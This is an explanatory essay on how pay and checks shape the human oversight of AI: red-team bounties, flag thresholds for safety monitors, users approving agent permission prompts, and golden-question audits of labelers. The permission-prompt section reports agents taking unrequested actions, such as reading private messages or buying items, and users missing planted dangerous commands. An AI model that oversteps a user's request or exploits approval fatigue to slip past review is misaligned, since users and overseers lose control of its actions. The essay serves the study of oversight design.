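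Developers should keep the duplicates even after they stop paying full price for them. If 40 people find the same weakness independently, a criminal will probably find it too. To learn which successes were luck, developers could also pay a smaller fee to people who rerun someone else's attack a fixed number of times and report the result, whether or not the attack works.

Paying for coverage means paying testers to examine everything on a list of harms, languages or tools. Dziemian and colleagues counted how many scenarios had at least one successful attack, and found 13 of 37 for Claude Opus 4.5 but all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Repeating an attack in the same scenario doesn't raise this count. But a fixed list can leave out the most important danger, just as Anthropic's list of examples in 2022 didn't lead anyone to test harmful code.

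The list will also contain many cells where testers find nothing, and they need to be paid for those too. But if a developer pays for each failed attempt, testers can earn money by making attempts that are bound to fail. Paying for time avoids this but leaves testers free to do little. The developer can reduce the problem by keeping complete transcripts and having an expert read some of them. Platforms like Gray Swan's already record every attempt, so the transcripts cost almost nothing extra. Complete transcripts are harder to get when testers can run a model on their own computers, as in OpenAI's 2025 contest. OpenAI asked participants to describe how they found each flaw, but people tend to leave dead ends out of such accounts.

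Teams paid a fixed fee can spend a week on a difficult attack that may lead nowhere, and report honestly if it does. They can also include specialists, whom Ganguli and colleagues recommended for subjects like chemistry. The experts they consulted also preferred pay for time over quotas, because quotas add to the stress of reading disturbing material. But a fixed-fee team has less reason to keep looking once it has produced a respectable report, and a developer that chooses and pays the team may prefer one that finds little.

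A developer can offer bounties to find new kinds of attack, then pay a separate team by the hour to measure how often each one works, how much harm it could do and which other attacks exploit the same weakness. This follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate work that is easy to measure from work that isn't. It is more practical here than in labeling, because one person can discover an attack and another can test it. Bounty hunters would still race to be first, but the developer would no longer have to estimate the model's failure rate from the attacks the hunters chose to submit.

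## What happens when monitors are rewarded for speed, for alarms or for silence?

A developer often can't check a monitor's judgment the way it can check a red-teamer's attack, by rerunning it. Suppose a monitor reads a conversation in which someone asks a chatbot which garden pesticides are the most poisonous. That person may have a toddler, be writing a crime novel or want to hurt somebody. The monitor has to flag the conversation or clear it, and will probably never learn which is true. With so little feedback, the monitor's decision can easily come to depend on what the employer rewards and punishes.

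### When an alarm pays

Let p be the chance, in the monitor's opinion, that a case is a real problem. A correct alarm earns the monitor a, a false alarm costs b and a missed problem costs m. These amounts can stand for money, but also for praise, blame or an argument with a manager. On average, flagging the case is worth p × a − (1 − p) × b, and clearing it is worth −p × m. A self-interested monitor flags the case if flagging is worth at least as much as clearing, which happens when

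p ≥ b / (a + b + m)

Some invented amounts show how much the threshold can move.

| What the employer rewards or punishes | a | b | m | The monitor flags a case if p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three outcomes | $4 | $1 | $5 | 10% |
| Correct alarms only | $4 | $0 | $0 | 0%, so every case |
| Mainly missed problems | $0 | $1 | $99 | 1% |
| False alarms only | $0 | $1 | $0 | 100%, so almost never |

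The last row covers monitors who are rewarded for silence. Few employers would write down such a rule, but a monitor may still work under one if engineers complain about every false alarm and nobody traces a missed problem back to the person who cleared it.

If the employer pays only for speed, all three amounts are zero and the monitor presses whichever button is faster. Clearing a case may take one click, while flagging it may require an explanation, so paying for speed often encourages silence too. Suppose the monitor in the first row also earns 20 cents per case and could finish six more cases in the time it takes to write up a flag. Each flag then costs the monitor another $1.20, which adds to the top of the fraction and raises the threshold from 10% to 22%.

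The right threshold for flagging a case depends on what false alarms and missed problems cost the developer. If a false alarm takes up $5 of a colleague's time and a missed problem does $5,000 of harm, the developer wants to hear about any case with at least a 0.1% chance of being real. The amounts at stake for the monitor can be much smaller, because only the ratio between them affects the threshold. Larger amounts in the same ratio give the monitor more reason to read carefully, but a monitor who is going to flag everything or clear everything has no reason to read at all.

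*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring as a problem of detecting signals. In this framework, a monitor's judgment is influenced by the perceived downsides of errors and interventions, but also by problems that better pay wouldn't fix, such as missing information, badly designed screens and poor training.

### Ninety problems in 5,085 flags

Even conscientious monitors raise mostly false alarms when problems are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are dangerous, and the monitors catch 90% of those but wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. They will flag 90 dangerous conversations and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the 5,085 flags are real. Reviewing them at five minutes each will take about 424 hours and turn up a real problem roughly once every five hours.

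Counting flags would be a bad way to judge these monitors. If they flagged harmless conversations twice as often, they would raise 10,080 flags and still find the same 90 problems. The colleague reading the flags would need twice as long or start to skim.

### Banks that cried wolf

Banks have faced a similar choice for decades. American banks must report any transaction they consider suspicious, and the law leaves "suspicious" vague so that criminals can't work around the rules. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) describes how the government fines banks for failing to report money laundering but never for reporting an honest customer. Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader, was one of the honest customers reported. In the formula, m is large and b is little more than the cost of the paperwork.

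In the model, a bank sees an imperfect sign of whether a transaction is criminal. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and uses that to decide what to investigate. A bank that has already examined a transaction reports it if

chance of laundering × chance that investigators discover it without a report × fine ≥ cost of a report

In an invented example, 1% of transactions are money laundering and the bank's test for suspicious transactions is right 90% of the time. A suspicious-looking transaction then has an 8.3% chance of being criminal, and an ordinary-looking one has a 0.11% chance. If a report costs $50 and investigators discover 10% of unreported laundering, a $6,000 fine for failing to report laundering is enough to make the bank report the suspicious-looking transactions. If the fine exceeds about $446,000, the bank reports the ordinary-looking ones too, and the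 reports become useless because every transaction has one. Takáts concludes that as fines rise, prosecutions should first increase and then fall back to where they would be if banks reported nothing.

Fines by FinCEN, the US agency that collects reports of suspicious transactions, grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from deposit-taking institutions rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN worried that institutions were filing more reports to protect themselves, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious."

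Takáts calls this evidence scattered and claims only that it is consistent with the model. Prosecutions started to fall before FinCEN imposed its first fine, although other fines had been rising since 1996. Prosecutors may also have turned to other crimes, and a national count of prosecutions can't show whether the typical report got worse.

In Italy, by contrast, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with a reprimand or a penalty. The increase included high-quality reports. The study compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they didn't inspect. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports had increased and become less informative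 in most countries, while the Netherlands got fewer and better ones. According to Gara and colleagues, the Dutch authorities relied more on educating banks and the American authorities more on harsh penalties.

These findings are compatible if the banks differed to begin with. Under pressure, a bank that hardly looks for money laundering can start looking, and one that already fears fines can end up reporting everything. An AI developer that punishes monitors for misses could get either result, depending on how carefully the monitors worked before.

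### Rare problems and wandering minds

Monitors also miss problems because the problems are rare, a cause unrelated to pay. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Targets are even rarer in breast cancer screening, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Experience doesn't fully prevent the effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also reports in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

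Some of these extra misses may come from reasonable guessing. Suppose a phrase appears in 90% of dangerous conversations and 5% of harmless ones. If half of all conversations are dangerous, one that contains the phrase has a 95% chance of being dangerous. If 1% are dangerous, the chance is 15%, and if 0.1% are, it is below 2%. A monitor who flags any conversation with at least a 10% chance of being dangerous would flag this one in the first two settings and clear it in the third, even if equally attentive in all three.

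But people do become less attentive. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to participants thinking about something else.

Giving people more time may not help much either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets: adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. Developers could create similar bursts by planting test cases, but in the experiment the bursts also caused more false alarms.

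Rewards still make some difference. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* varied how often targets appeared and how much people earned for finding them. Rarity had the stronger effect, but people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal.

A developer whose monitors miss many problems therefore shouldn't assume that a speed bonus is to blame. It could test this by removing the bonus for a randomly chosen half of the monitors. Any misses that remained in that group would have other causes, and the rarity of problems would be an obvious candidate. However, all these experiments used pictures, and spotting problems in a long conversation may be easier or harder.

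### Moderators with targets

Companies that employ content moderators can set targets for accuracy as well as speed, but when few answers break the rules, an accuracy target can reward moderators for approving everything. Suppose 1% of chatbot answers break the rules. A moderator who approves everything without reading is right 99% of the time. One who reads carefully, catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly removes 5% of the good ones is right about 95% of the time. Only the first would meet a 98% target. An employer can avoid this by measuring separately how many bad answers a moderator catches and how many good ones they remove.

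Companies are also giving much of this work to AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Axios that AI already did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). Meta employees have since described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and AI systems that take down acceptable posts because they miss nuance. Meta replies that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more real violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

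That comparison would be more useful if Meta had also reported how long the moderators had for each post and what their managers rewarded. A system can easily outperform people who are rushing to meet a quota. If AI takes over the simple cases, a larger share of the remaining moderators' cases will be difficult, and a time limit based on the old mix will be too short.

### Conversations that might lead to violence

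OpenAI uses software to find conversations that may involve planned violence, and trained staff then read those conversations in context. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the reviewers can dismiss a case, ban the user or send the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI doesn't explain how it judges or rewards the reviewers. Its *Helping people when they need it most* calls them "a small team", and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with millions of messages.

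Missing a real threat can be disastrous. In September 2026, British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. They allege that the company flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has tested these claims or applied a duty to warn to an AI company.

If courts do impose such a duty, they will increase the penalty for a miss. Some increase may be justified, as it seems to have been for the Italian banks. But if OpenAI paid heavily for misses and nothing for false alarms, its safest policy would be to tell the police about everyone who asks about poison, including novelists. Officers would then have less time for each warning, and innocent people would have to explain their conversations to them.

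Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI published this number without a baseline. That many referrals could mean that reviewers are careful, overcautious or overwhelmed. Like the number of reports from fusion centers, the figure needs some account of what happened next, such as how many referrals the police found useful.

### Approving what an AI agent does

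Millions of people now act as monitors without being hired for it. An AI agent that writes code or books travel may ask its user for permission before it deletes a file or spends money. Refusing delays the user's own work, while most approvals do no harm.

People who use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove they are careless, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands and even a careful person would approve nearly all of them. The same users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work. They also start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that doesn't ask for permission.

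Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by having a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. During each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

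Anthropic used these results to promote auto mode, and the comparison has gaps. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. Anthropic also doesn't report how often auto mode blocked safe commands in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the testers' result is striking, because they needed no special knowledge of the project to see that the command was dangerous. It was also the only dangerous command among dozens of harmless prompts, so some testers would probably have missed it even if they had been offered a bonus for catching it.

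Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve or refuse each action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them. A third group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

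| | Asked about everything | AI reviewed first | Made their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who made rules saw fewer prompts but let more unrequested actions through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but usually said yes when prompted. Perhaps making the rules left them feeling protected, though Yan didn't test this.

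Participants were selective. Those who were asked about everything allowed 94% of the actions their task required, compared with 40% of the unrequested ones. Some approvals may have been sensible, since 88% of this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would appreciate. In contrast, 35% let it read private messages. Yan paid everyone a flat $10 and the actions weren't real, so participants lost nothing by approving a bad one.

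Users also approve actions they can't judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking permission, sometimes to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run setup.py is approving whatever code that file contains.

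Developers should be careful about treating approvals as a sign of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust. An agent trained on those approvals could learn that people welcome actions they never really considered.

### Fewer and better cases

A developer can reduce how many cases its monitors see by filtering out harmless ones. In the earlier example, suppose a better filter still catches 90% of the dangerous conversations but wrongly flags only 0.5% of the harmless ones. Flags fall from 5,085 to about 590, and 15% of the flagged conversations are dangerous. Reading them takes about 49 hours instead of 424, and the monitor no longer has to search for something that almost never appears.

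Sorting an AI system's answers by how doubtful they are can save reviewers work even when it doesn't make the system more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test called READY in which two systems had almost the same accuracy when working alone. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of the work from one system but only 29.6% from the other, probably because the second gave better clues about which of its answers were doubtful.

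But in Yan's experiment, filtering the prompts didn't lead people to block more unrequested actions. The AI reviewer sent people all seven of these actions and only three others, which raised their share of the prompts from 39% to 70%. They were common even without the filter, so a filter may help more when only one case in a thousand is bad. Nobody sees what a filter lets through, so somebody still has to check some of the cases it classifies as harmless.

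*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed what a task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. An employer that measured only speed would have judged the display a success. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests a simpler change, telling users in the approval prompt whether they can undo the action. They could then approve easily reversible actions quickly and save their attention for the rest.

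### Asking how sure the monitor is

In Takáts's model, reports lose their value partly because a bank can only report a transaction or stay silent. A monitor who can also give the probability that a flag is a real problem, such as 2% or 60%, helps colleagues decide what to read first. If they have time for only 500 of the 5,085 flags and choose at random, they will see about 9 of the 90 real problems. They should find more if they start with the flags the monitor rated most likely to be real.

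A developer can encourage honest estimates with a penalty of (r − x)², where r is the probability the monitor reports and x is 1 if the problem is real and 0 if it isn't. If the monitor believes the probability is p, reporting r instead raises the average penalty they expect by (r − p)², so they minimize it by reporting p.

Unfortunately, this reward is weak where monitors need it. If the largest possible penalty is $10, someone who believes the chance is 2% but writes 0% loses an average of 0.4 cents. Few people would read a long conversation to avoid losing that amount. The developer could increase the penalty for missing a real problem, but it also has to find out whether each problem was real, which is difficult when everyone has cleared the case.

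### Making it safe to be wrong

Monitors who stay silent because they fear blame need protection when a reasonable alarm turns out to be false. If a correct alarm earns $4, a miss costs $5 and a false alarm costs $8, the monitor flags cases with at least a 47% chance of being real. Reducing the penalty for a false alarm to $1 lowers that threshold to 10%. Removing the penalty would make the monitor flag everything, so the protection should depend on the monitor giving a reason that an experienced colleague would accept, whatever the outcome.

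Takáts recommends nearly the opposite for banks, because they already report too much. Lower fines, or a "safe harbor" that temporarily exempts banks with a good reporting record from fines, would reduce the cost of a miss. A fee for each report would raise the cost of a false alarm, and the government could return the money to the industry without removing the incentive. A developer could get a similar effect by limiting how many urgent flags each monitor can raise a week, though the limit would need an exception for weeks with many real emergencies.

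A developer therefore has to know whether its monitors flag too much or too little before it changes what they earn. False alarms are fairly easy to find, because colleagues read the flagged cases anyway, but misses are much harder. The monitors in the earlier example cleared 94,915 conversations, of which only 10 were dangerous. Someone checking a random sample of these would have to read about 9,500, on average, to find one miss.

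## How well do audits and questions with known answers work?

Checking a sample of finished work can prevent mistakes as well as find them. If labelers or monitors know that someone will check part of their work and penalize errors, they have a reason to be careful with all of it. Such an audit can work even if it misses most careless work, as long as the expected penalty outweighs what people gain by being careless.

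Suppose a developer checks a share q of a labeler's work, and each error it finds costs the labeler an amount F. Being careful pays if

q × F × fall in the error rate ≥ value of the extra time

In the earlier comparison of careful and quick labelers, careful labels took 4 minutes longer each, and 10% of them were wrong, compared with 40% of quick labels. At the quick labeler's earnings of $30 an hour, those 4 minutes are worth $2.

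| Share of labels checked | Penalty needed for each error found |
|---|---|
| 5% | $133 |
| 20% | $33 |
| 100% | $6.67 |

The labeler earns $1 per label, so the penalty is far more than the pay even if the developer checks every label. The table assumes that the labeler could spend the 4 minutes on other quick work that nobody checks. If this project is the only work available, every extra quick label also risks a penalty, so a penalty of $36 would be enough if the developer checks 5% of labels, and $9 would be enough if the developer checks 20%.

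Developers can't realistically impose such penalties. At $133, one discovered error would cost a careful labeler 13 hours' pay. Even careful labelers make mistakes, so they would lose an average of 67 cents of every dollar they earned. Few would accept those terms, and the developer would struggle to collect the money from someone in another country who can close their account. In a preference comparison, the "error" may also be an honest difference of opinion. A platform can refuse to pay for a bad label, but the labeler then loses only $1.

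### Dismissal, reputation and bonuses

Buyers therefore look for other things a labeler can lose, such as the job itself. If the developer checks 5% of labels and dismisses people at their first error, a quick labeler will last an average of 50 labels, or 1 hour and 40 minutes. A careful one will last an average of 200 labels, or 20 hours. The rule removes quick labelers sooner, but it also removes careful ones. It won't deter someone who can open another account, or someone like Katya, whose project stopped after two days anyway.

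A reputation score, such as the approval rating on Mechanical Turk, can make bad work count against a worker on later projects. But the score is only useful if buyers reject bad work, and researchers on Prolific approved almost all the work that people had done with ChatGPT's help.

A bonus gives the labeler something to lose without requiring anyone to collect a fine. Developers often base it on golden questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in with ordinary ones. Suppose a batch of 100 labels contains 20 golden questions, and the labeler earns a bonus for getting at least 16 of them right. A careful labeler will pass about 96% of the time and a quick one about 5%. Labeling the whole batch carefully takes an extra 400 minutes of the labeler's time, worth $200, so the bonus has to be about $221 to make care worthwhile. With only 10 golden questions and a pass mark of 8, the quick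 labeler would pass 17% of the time, and the bonus would have to be $262.

That triples the price of a batch, but the developer may still get more information for the money. The 80 ordinary labels from a careful person cost about $7 per bit of information, compared with about $34 for quick labels without a bonus. The calculation depends on the golden questions being as hard as the others and on the labeler having only two choices, careful or quick.

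### Checking against an expert or against the labeler

A developer without golden questions can have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues examined how many checks this takes. In their coin-toss model, η is the share of pairs that a labeler reads properly. The chance of agreeing with the expert is

P(agree) = (1 + c × η) / 2

Here c is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (pₑ − ½), where p is the chance that a careful labeler picks answer A and pₑ is the chance that the expert does. If both nearly always choose the same answer, c is close to 1. On close calls, c is almost zero, and agreement is close to 50% whether or not the labeler reads anything.

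Their alternative is a self-consistency check, in which the developer shows the labeler some pairs twice and counts how often the choice stays the same. That makes an expert unnecessary and allows for unusual tastes, because each person only has to agree with themselves. The chance of agreement is then

P(same choice) = ½ + η × (1 − δ) / 2

where δ/2 is how often a careful person changes their mind. The table applies both formulas to a developer that wants to tell a labeler who reads everything from one who reads 80%, with at most a 5% risk of misjudging either.

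| Type of check | Agreement if the labeler reads everything | If the labeler reads 80% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear pairs (careful people and experts choose A 90% of the time) | 82% | 75.6% | About 440 |
| Expert, close calls (60%) | 52% | 51.6% | About 170,000 |
| Repeated pairs, careful people change their minds 1% of the time | 99% | 89.2% | About 60 |
| Repeated pairs, careful people change their minds 10% of the time | 90% | 82% | About 200 |

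Real datasets contain a mix of clear and close pairs. On three of the four that Liu and colleagues examined, a developer would need 100 to 500 expert checks per labeler to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. These figures are a best case, since they assume the checker knows what share of people would prefer each answer. If a labeler produces 1,000 labels a week and the developer wants a weekly assessment, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues note that the developer could instead hire the experts to do the labeling, but would still need a way to check the experts.

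Self-consistency did better in their tests, especially on the dataset with the most close calls. But the labelers were simulated, so no real person labeled a pair twice. The main simulations assumed that careful people change their minds on 1% of pairs. That may be too low, since Dsouza and Kovatchev's students often gave scores that contradicted their own choices. If careful people changed their minds on 30% of pairs, the developer would need nearly 1,500 repeats.

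More seriously, the model treats all careless choices as random. A labeler who always picks the longer answer makes the same choice each time a pair is repeated, and so scores better on consistency than a careful reader. Someone who asks a chatbot will also be fairly consistent. A bonus for self-consistency would therefore give labelers a reason to replace random shortcuts, which mostly cancel out in training, with consistent ones, which don't. The developer can use repeated pairs to find people who click at random, but it needs another test for people who follow a simple rule.

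### Labelers who aim for the pass mark

A longer test should be more reliable. If the pass mark is 80%, a labeler who is consistently right 90% of the time will fail about 7% of tests with 10 questions but fewer than one in 1,000 tests with 100 questions. As long as the labeler's accuracy doesn't change, each additional batch of the same size divides the risk of an undeserved failure by roughly the same factor.

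But people can respond to the test. On the 100-question test, the same labeler could let their accuracy slip to 85% and still pass about 93% of the time. The longer the test, the closer to the pass mark they can safely go. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proves that the remaining uncertainty about who gets the bonus then shrinks only in proportion to

1 / √(n × log n)

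where n is the number of questions. Luck typically moves the share of right answers by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and a strategic labeler keeps only a slightly larger safety margin than that. Liu and colleagues had already proved this for counts of matching labels. The later paper extends it to a wide range of quality estimates, including scores for written answers.

This uncertainty costs the developer money, because people who dislike risk want higher pay if bad luck can cost them their bonus. Liu and colleagues measure the developer's loss against a case where it can see the labeler's quality directly. With a pass mark, the loss shrinks at the slow rate above. If pay instead rises steadily with the share of checks passed, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no other contract makes it shrink at a faster rate. For a developer that starts with 100 checks, the two rates imply roughly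 the following.

| Target | Checks needed with a pass mark | Checks needed with proportional pay |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the loss | 320 | 200 |
| Reduce it to a tenth | 5,400 | 1,000 |

The rates describe what happens as the number of checks grows large, so they can't show which scheme is better with 10 or 20 questions. But they suggest that a developer with hundreds of checks per labeler should consider dropping the pass mark. In theory, a single check would be enough if labelers didn't mind risk and the developer could impose any penalty, but this would again require fines that nobody could collect.

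Developers also don't know how burdensome their labelers find extra effort, so they can't calculate the right bonus in advance. Liu and colleagues simulated a company that tried 30 combinations of bonus and pass mark, repeating those that worked well. After 1,500 rounds, it did 99.6% as well as it would have with the best combination. Few labeling projects offer the same people 1,500 contracts, but a developer could try several options on separate groups.

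### Choosing the questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends golden questions whose answers are certain and that look like ordinary tasks. If careful people split evenly on a question, a labeler's answer doesn't show how much effort they made, and labelers who can spot the test may work hard only on that part. The paper suggests using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of golden questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. That is 10 for a worker who provides 100 labels, and about 52 for one who provides 2,700, the average on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

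To find suitable questions cheaply, the golden questions paper uses a reward model to score every pair and selects the pairs where the model's confidence is highest. In the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence, the model's choice matched the existing label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets. The paper suggests that experts then review the selection.

The experiment with 90 people on Prolific tested whether such questions identify careful labelers. Each person chose the safer of two replies in nine pairs and earned a bonus of half the basic pay for getting both golden questions right. For 45 people, the golden questions were real comparisons that the reward model had selected. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which reply to choose, a common attention check in surveys.

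| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who passed | People who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Real comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Comparison with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The groups differed by 11 percentage points on the real comparisons and by 7 on the instructions. This is weak evidence that real comparisons work better, because the difference between the two gaps is less than a third of one question per person. The instructions may also have confused some careful readers. In the version the paper prints, one instruction was to pick a reply that explained how to humiliate a former partner, although the task was to pick the safer reply.

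The experiment had no group without a bonus, so it doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. It also doesn't show how well golden questions predict performance on close calls, since the other seven pairs had fairly clear answers too. Two questions are a poor test, because someone who answers 60% of questions correctly will get both right 36% of the time.

Another problem with choosing questions by a reward model's certainty is that the clearest pairs are often the easiest. If people who skim get 85% of these pairs right instead of 60%, they will pass the 10-question test 82% of the time. A good golden question has an answer that is certain once the labeler has done the work but isn't obvious at a glance. The deposit example would be a good one, because answer B looks better until someone searches for the law it cites. Such questions take experts longer to write, and a reward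 model that prefers confident answers probably won't find them.

### When labelers recognize the questions

Good golden questions cost money, so developers are tempted to use the same ones repeatedly. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* warns that workers notice and flag questions from a small pool. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a tool that does this systematically. A browser plug-in sends information about the tasks its users see to an external server, which identifies the tasks that are probably golden questions. Golden questions soon stand out if hundreds of labelers see each one and only three see each ordinary pair.

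If a quick labeler learns the answers to half of the golden questions, their chance of passing the 10-question test rises from 17% to 68%. The developer may not notice the leak, because better work would also raise scores.

In the experiment by Checco and colleagues, however, workers who used the tool spent more time on the questions it flagged without neglecting the rest, and the overall quality of their work rose. Perhaps seeing the flags reminded them that someone was checking. People who install such a tool to do less work may behave differently, so a developer shouldn't count on the same improvement.

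Developers can replace golden questions regularly, or generate new ones by altering old ones. They can also choose which labels to check after the labeler submits them. Labelers then can't recognize the test or share it in advance, because any label might be checked. But an expert has to work out the answer for each label checked, whereas a developer can reuse one golden question for many labelers.

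### Unreliable checkers and wrong answer keys

Audits often rely on reviewers who have the same incentives as the people they review. A reviewer who earns a fixed sum per check has a reason to approve work without reading it, and one who earns a bonus for each error found has a reason to invent errors. In the audit condition, poor reviewing has the same effect as checking fewer labels:

q × F × fall in the error rate × (s − f) ≥ value of the extra time

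Here s is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer marks as wrong, and f is the share of right labels that the reviewer marks as wrong. If s is 60% and f is 10%, the necessary penalty doubles. When the developer checks 5% of labels, for example, it rises from $133 to $267. If the reviewer decides at random, s and f are equal and no penalty is large enough.

Someone therefore has to check the reviewers, but each level of checking can be much smaller than the last. If reviewers check 5% of 10,000 labels and a senior person rechecks 5% of those reviews, the senior person reads only 25 reviews. Someone on the developer's own staff, who will have to work with the trained model, could read these carefully. Twenty-five is too few to judge a dozen reviewers individually, but the developer can also give reviewers some labels it knows are wrong and count how many they catch.

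Answer keys contain mistakes too. Humanity's Last Exam had wrong answers in its key even though experts had reviewed it. Such mistakes hurt careful labelers more than quick ones. If one answer in ten is wrong, a careful labeler's chance of passing the 10-question test falls from 93% to 74%, while a quick labeler's falls from 17% to 14%.

These figures assume that mistakes in the answer key are random. Keys from a reward model may be consistently biased, for example toward answers that express no doubt. A labeler who correctly prefers the more cautious answer will then lose the bonus, while one who copies answers from a similar model will earn it. A developer can look for these mistakes in the golden questions that its most reliable labelers keep getting "wrong". It should also let labelers appeal, since a careful person who fails may be the first to notice a bad key.

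### When nobody knows the answer

For some tasks, such as comparing two answers about how to comfort a grieving friend, no expert can write an answer key. If an expert marked one choice as wrong, labelers would learn to guess the expert's taste.

The developer could use golden questions only for the clear cases and hope that labelers treat the rest with the same care. This works if the two kinds of task look alike. If labelers can tell them apart, they face the choice Holmstrom and Milgrom described, of how to divide their effort between work the employer measures and work it doesn't. They can read the clear cases carefully and guess on the close calls. Developers often want human judgment most for the close calls, since software can already handle many of the clear cases.

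Developers can sometimes check part of the work instead. An expert may not be able to say which of two legal memos is better but can check whether the labeler noticed that a citation was false. The labeler then has to write an explanation or fill in a checklist as well as choose a memo, so each label takes longer. Developers can also compare labelers with one another, which doesn't require an answer key but has its own weaknesses.

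### Planted cases for monitors

Known answers are especially useful for judging monitors, because the dangerous conversations they miss are hard to find among all the ones they clear. If the developer in the earlier example plants 900 dangerous conversations among its 100,000 and the monitors find 810, it can estimate that they catch 90% of such cases, give or take about 2 percentage points. Planting them also raises the share of dangerous conversations from 0.1% to about 1%.

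Airports have used tests with known answers for years. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they found it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require it. At many airports that follow EU rules, screeners who find too few of the fake threats must take more training and pass a test before returning to work. This can give screeners a reason to be careful without fining them.

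Screeners at the European airport in the study found 88% of the fake threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate how realistic 600 of the images were. The screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic, either because the software had placed the object badly, as when a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because no terrorist would hide it there, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse. Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so screeners would likely find fewer than 88% of real threats. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more fake threats also do better on certification tests.

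Planted cases may improve detection as well as measure it. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays that contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. In a later experiment with two different targets, the share found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms didn't increase in either experiment, but they did in the earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which used short bursts in which targets were common.

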